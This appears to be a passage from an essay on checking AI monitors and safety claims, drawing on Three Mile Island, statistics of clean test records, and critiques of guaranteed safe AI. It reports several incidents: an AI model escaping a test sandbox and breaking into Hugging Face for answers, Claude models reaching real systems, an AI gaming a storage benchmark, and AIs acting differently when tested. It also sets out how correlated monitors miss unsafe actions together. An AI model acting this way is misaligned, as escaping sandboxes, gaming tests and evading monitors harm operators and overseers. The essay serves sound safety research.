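over eight times the figure for independent monitors. If 1 action in 1,000 is unsafe and the false alarms are independent at 2 per cent each, silence from both monitors leaves a chance of about 1 in 46,000, not 1 in 380,000. False alarms meanwhile add up if any monitor can raise the alarm. Nine monitors with independent false alarms would together flag about 17 per cent of safe actions.

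With three or more monitors, even the correlations between every pair don't determine how often all of them are wrong together. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites another work's proof of this for evaluators. For example, suppose each of three monitors misses half of all unsafe actions, and the misses of any two are uncorrelated. If all three are independent, they all miss the same action one time in eight. But suppose there are four equally common kinds of unsafe action. Each of the first three kinds gets past only one monitor, a different one for each kind, and the fourth gets past all three. Each monitor still misses half, and each pair is still uncorrelated, but all three now miss the same action one time in four.

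When monitors disagree, the overseer can tell that at least one is wrong, but a mistake they all share produces no disagreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that checking models' answers for contradictions also fails when their shared error is consistent. Monitors from different companies aren't necessarily independent either, as Kohli's seven families illustrate. To find out what silence from all the monitors means, a designer has to run them on the same known unsafe actions and count how many actions every monitor misses.

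## Checking whether actions judged safe are safe

Suppose a reviewer has to accept or reject a designer's rule for the moving cart, "signal at readings of 5 or lower". The rule comes with a proof that the overseer knows each move is safe when it signals. Even if the proof is correct, the cart may still reach position 8, because the proof covers only the runs the designer put in the model.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, call the difference between the assumed environment and the real one the *model gap*. They argue that nobody can generally certify that this gap is closed in an open, changing world. Reasoning inside the model can't establish that nothing important is missing, because that depends on what lies outside the model. Adding detail only raises the same question about the larger model.

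They allow exceptions for bounded problems, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where a designer can check all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. But this can prove only that the arithmetic is correct, not that the circuit is fast enough or works when hot.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at one of the Three Mile Island reactors in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

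*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, found that a control-room light misled the operators. The light showed only that the control system had signaled a valve to close, not that the valve had closed. The plant had added the light after the valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier.

The operators' model left out a run in which the signal is sent but the valve stays open. The light is enough to know that the valve is closed only if that run is excluded, because including it means the light looks the same whether the valve is open or closed.

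The operators also saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure. They mistakenly thought the system was overfilling and cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Their model left out runs in which the level rises while the reactor is losing water. The Commission concluded that full emergency cooling would have prevented the damage to the reactor core even with the valve stuck open.

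Both missing runs had already happened elsewhere. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor came from the same supplier. The level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling. The reactor was at only 9 per cent power and the leak lasted about 20 minutes, so the incident did no serious harm. An engineer at the supplier urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but 13 months later none had reached Three Mile Island.

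### List the excluded runs

An audit of a finished rule starts with a list of the runs the designer left out and the reason for each exclusion. A good reason might be a mechanical stop that prevents the event, a measured rate that is low enough, or another safeguard that deals with it. "It has never happened here" is a weak reason unless someone has counted how often it could have happened. For the cart, the list might begin like this:

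| Runs left out | Reason to ask for | Warning sign during use |
|---|---|---|
| The reading is off by more than 1 | Measurements of this sensor in all weathers | A reading more than 3 above or 2 below the last one |
| One signal moves the cart more than one position | A mechanical stop | A reading more than 1 above the number of signals so far |
| The sensor freezes | A self-test before each signal | The same reading after many signals |
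| Someone forges the readings | A sealed cable and an access log | A broken seal |

A program can check for most of these signs and halt the cart when one appears. Krentsel and colleagues recommend such a monitor for every important observable assumption. They also want operators to add independent measurements, because a monitor built from the same documents as the system may miss whatever those documents omit.

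The list should include assumptions about the tests themselves. In 2026, during a test of hacking ability, an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment and reached the internet. It then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. A review of 141,006 other test runs found three in which Claude models reached real organisations' systems through a misconfigured environment, although they had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access. In both cases, the evaluators had assumed that the environment was isolated. Krentsel and colleagues advise evaluators to list isolation as an assumption and verify it before the test.

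The reviewer can find out how much an exclusion matters by putting the excluded runs back and working out the rule again. If the cart's readings can be off by 2, the overseer may signal only at 4 or lower. The limit is also 4 if a signal can move the cart two positions. If both can happen, the limit is 3. A cautious designer who checked each fault separately would choose 4, but the cart could still reach position 8 if both faults occurred together. American regulators made the same mistake before the Three Mile Island accident, when they required applicants for reactor licences to analyse single failures but not two independent failures at once.

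Every repair changes the list of possible failures. In the NASA memorandum *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism*, Chen (2025) gives the example of an aircraft with three computers that back each other up. If they all run the same operating system, one bug can stop all three. Running different software on each makes that less likely but creates new ways for the computers to interact badly with the rest of the aircraft. Changes outside the system can also affect the list. Krentsel and colleagues mention a program that runs correctly until a driver update reduces the memory available to it.

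### Find the facts that no observation tracks

For each fact that safety depends on, the reviewer should ask what physically produces the overseer's observation. At Three Mile Island, the signal to the valve controlled the light, so the valve's actual position could not affect the light. An engineer could have discovered this by holding the valve open during a test and watching the panel.

Some instruments give accurate readings only under normal conditions. Several at Three Mile Island went off their scales during the accident, when the operators most needed them. Operators can also miss an instrument that is working. At Three Mile Island, a maintenance tag covered one of the two lights showing that valves on the emergency water lines to the steam generators were closed.

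Software tests can have the same defect. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI that had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data under a name and retrieves it later. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the AI's version saved only the pattern's starting number and regenerated the data on request. It was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but no test checked whether it could store data it couldn't predict.

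### Check that the overseer can work it out in time

The formal definition of knowledge ignores how long the reasoning takes, but a real overseer has a deadline. The operators at Three Mile Island had plenty of evidence of a leak. The temperature in the pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and one of their emergency procedures listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the pipe had often been close to 200°F because of a small leak, and the shift supervisor attributed the higher reading to leftover heat.

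More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators couldn't silence the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two hours behind. The operators had reduced the emergency cooling within the first five minutes.

A reviewer should rehearse decisions with the real displays and deadline, and include situations the overseer hasn't practised. The simulator used to train the Three Mile Island operators could not reproduce the conditions they faced. If the overseer is a program, the reviewer should time its slowest decisions. If the answer comes too late, the designer needs a simpler test or a safe default. The rule "Keep the emergency cooling on unless you know that the core is covered" would have worked at Three Mile Island without anyone having to diagnose the valve.

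### Measure both errors by another route

The reviewer then checks the overseer's decisions against a source of information the overseer doesn't use. For the cart, a person can measure its position with a tape, since checking the sensor's log again would only repeat the sensor's errors. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, which found that 7.8 per cent of the solutions accepted as correct failed tests written by the software's developers.

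The sample has to include refusals as well as clearances. Suppose an overseer handles 10,000 requests, clears 8,000 and refuses 2,000. Inspectors check 1,000 of the clearances and find 2 unsafe. They check 200 of the refusals and find that 90 were safe. Scaled up, that makes 16 false clearances and 900 needless refusals:

| | Cleared | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 7,984 | 900 | 8,884 |
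| Unsafe | 16 | 1,100 | 1,116 |

Only 0.2 per cent of the requests the overseer clears are unsafe, but it clears 1.4 per cent of the unsafe requests. The reviewer needs both figures, because the first also depends on how common unsafe requests are. If a learned monitor supplies the evidence, the reviewer needs to check its miss rate in the same way.

Needless refusals can go unnoticed indefinitely, because a refused action has no outcome to learn from. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in AI agents, where an agent acts on a false belief about the world and its actions produce data that seem to confirm that belief. An overseer who wrongly believes that position 5 is unsafe will never send the cart there and will never see it stand there safely. Inspectors therefore need to examine some refused cases without carrying out the action.

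Much of this measurement can happen before the overseer controls anything. Krentsel and colleagues suggest first replaying old cases, then running the new system alongside the existing one without affecting users, then using it for a small group of users and gradually expanding.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose inspectors check 3,000 independent authorised actions and find no unsafe outcome. If the true rate of unsafe outcomes were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent, so the inspectors can put the rate at no more than about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. After n clean trials, the general limit is

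1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The statistician Hanley described this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise call an operation safe because no patient has yet come to harm. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and lowering it to 1 in a million takes about 3 million. A single unsafe outcome among the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent.

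The 95 per cent is not the probability that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. That also depends on what people knew beforehand, which is the subject of Winkler, Smith and Fryback's *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Suppose nine designs in ten have a rate of 0.15 per cent and the tenth has a rate of 0.05 per cent. A design from the worse group passes 3,000 trials 1.1 per cent of the time, and one from the better group passes 22.3 per cent of the time. After a clean record, the chance that the design is one of the worse ones is still

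(0.9 × 0.011) ÷ (0.9 × 0.011 + 0.1 × 0.223) ≈ 31 per cent.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 actions took place in 30 sessions and a faulty sensor would spoil a whole session, the inspectors have only 30 independent trials, and the limit is nearly 10 per cent of sessions.

The limit applies only to conditions similar to those in the sample. If 30 of the 3,000 actions took place in fog, the limit for fog alone is nearly 10 per cent. The system itself can also change the conditions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of self-driving cars that pass a million-mile test, after which human drivers get used to them and drive more aggressively around them. An AI that can recognise a test may also behave differently outside it.

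The nuclear industry also had a clean record. According to the President's Commission, years without evidence of harm to the public had turned a belief that nuclear plants were safe into a conviction. By 1979, American plants had run for just over 400 reactor-years. Even with no serious accident in that time, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the accident rate of 0.75 per cent per reactor-year. With the 72 reactors then operating, that would allow about one accident every two years. A 1974 government study had estimated a high enough probability that the industry should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island by then.

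### Safety proofs relative to a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give enough confidence in AI systems that could do great harm. They propose *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The world model does the same job as the designer's set of runs, so the guarantee has the same limit.

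They support the proposal with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. They also note that ChatGPT went through months of testing, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification showed that bugs in the program wouldn't cause a failure, but it didn't cover a defective transistor or the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from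 50 to 40 per cent. Dickson adds that the most worrying AI threats involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model or measure in enough detail.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly objects that a world model moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that effort listing threats and asking directly why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

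*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, argues that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof based on that holds for every temperature below 50. Similarly, the cart's model assumes a maximum sensor error without predicting the actual error. The model also doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. If observations depart from the model during use, a monitor can switch to a simpler backup controller. With this fallback, the verifier only has to prove, a few steps ahead, that the backup could still recover.

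Other defenders want to narrow the task. One commenter on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that the proposals include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and that proving this doesn't require simulating the human body. Another argues that engineers can design systems to be verifiable.

These replies answer the demand for exactness, but they don't establish that the real run stays within the loose model. A limit of 50 degrees doesn't help if the temperature reaches 60. The monitor helps only if some observation shows that the run has left the model. At Three Mile Island, a monitor that checked only the valve light would have missed the leak, but one that compared pressure and water level might have caught it.

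Dalrymple and colleagues include the risk that the model is wrong in the safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the only evidence for the model is 3,000 trials without an error, ε could be 0.1 per cent. Over 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety would then fall to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Raising that figure takes better evidence about the model rather than a better proof.

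They also reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is their best argument, and it also brings their position closer to that of Hatfield-Dodds, since a list of threats and a list of excluded runs contain much the same information.

Later work has concentrated on the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but says verifiable world models are still challenging to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models whose errors people can measure, which could give ε a numerical value. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to use, because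 errors can also enter through memory, planning or later updates.

The British research agency ARIA funds the largest test of the idea described in these works, a programme called Safeguarded AI. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had dropped plans to train specialised AI because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann reports that the programme moved £18 million to verification tools and now considers timely international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI less likely.

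The programme is starting with cybersecurity, where formal proofs already have a track record. In an earlier American project, verified software components in real systems, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is developing tools to help people audit them.

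### What it takes to know that a system is safe

People with the same evidence can disagree about whether anyone knows a system is safe. In Chen's example, John reads expert reviews and crash-test results before buying a car, and says he knows it is safe. Jeanine, an engineer who designed part of its safety system, says neither of them knows, because neither understands how all the parts work together.

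Chen defends *epistemic contextualism*, the view that the meaning of "knows" depends partly on the situation of the person using the word. To know that the car is safe, someone must rule out every relevant way it could be unsafe, and the speaker's situation determines which ways are relevant. John has ruled out poor crash-test results, but Jeanine's job requires her to consider many less likely failures, so both can be right. In terms of runs, each speaker uses a different model.

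One objection is that John and Jeanine seem to disagree, but this view implies that they are only talking past each other. Chen replies that they can also disagree about which standard is better. This explains why they argue but doesn't settle which standard is better, and a reviewer has to choose one before accepting the car.

The view also has trouble when the car has a hidden defect that John had no reason to consider. If only the failures relevant to John count, the view implies that he knows the car is safe even though it isn't. The philosopher David Lewis, whose work Chen draws on, avoids this by always counting the actual situation as relevant. John then doesn't know that the car is safe, but he can't tell from his evidence that he doesn't know it.

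Chen sees safety regulation as a way for companies and regulators to agree on which failures someone must rule out. Buyers like John then benefit from checks they couldn't make themselves. But Chen warns that regulations give false confidence if they cover less than buyers expect. The President's Commission found that the nuclear industry had come to equate meeting the regulations with being safe.
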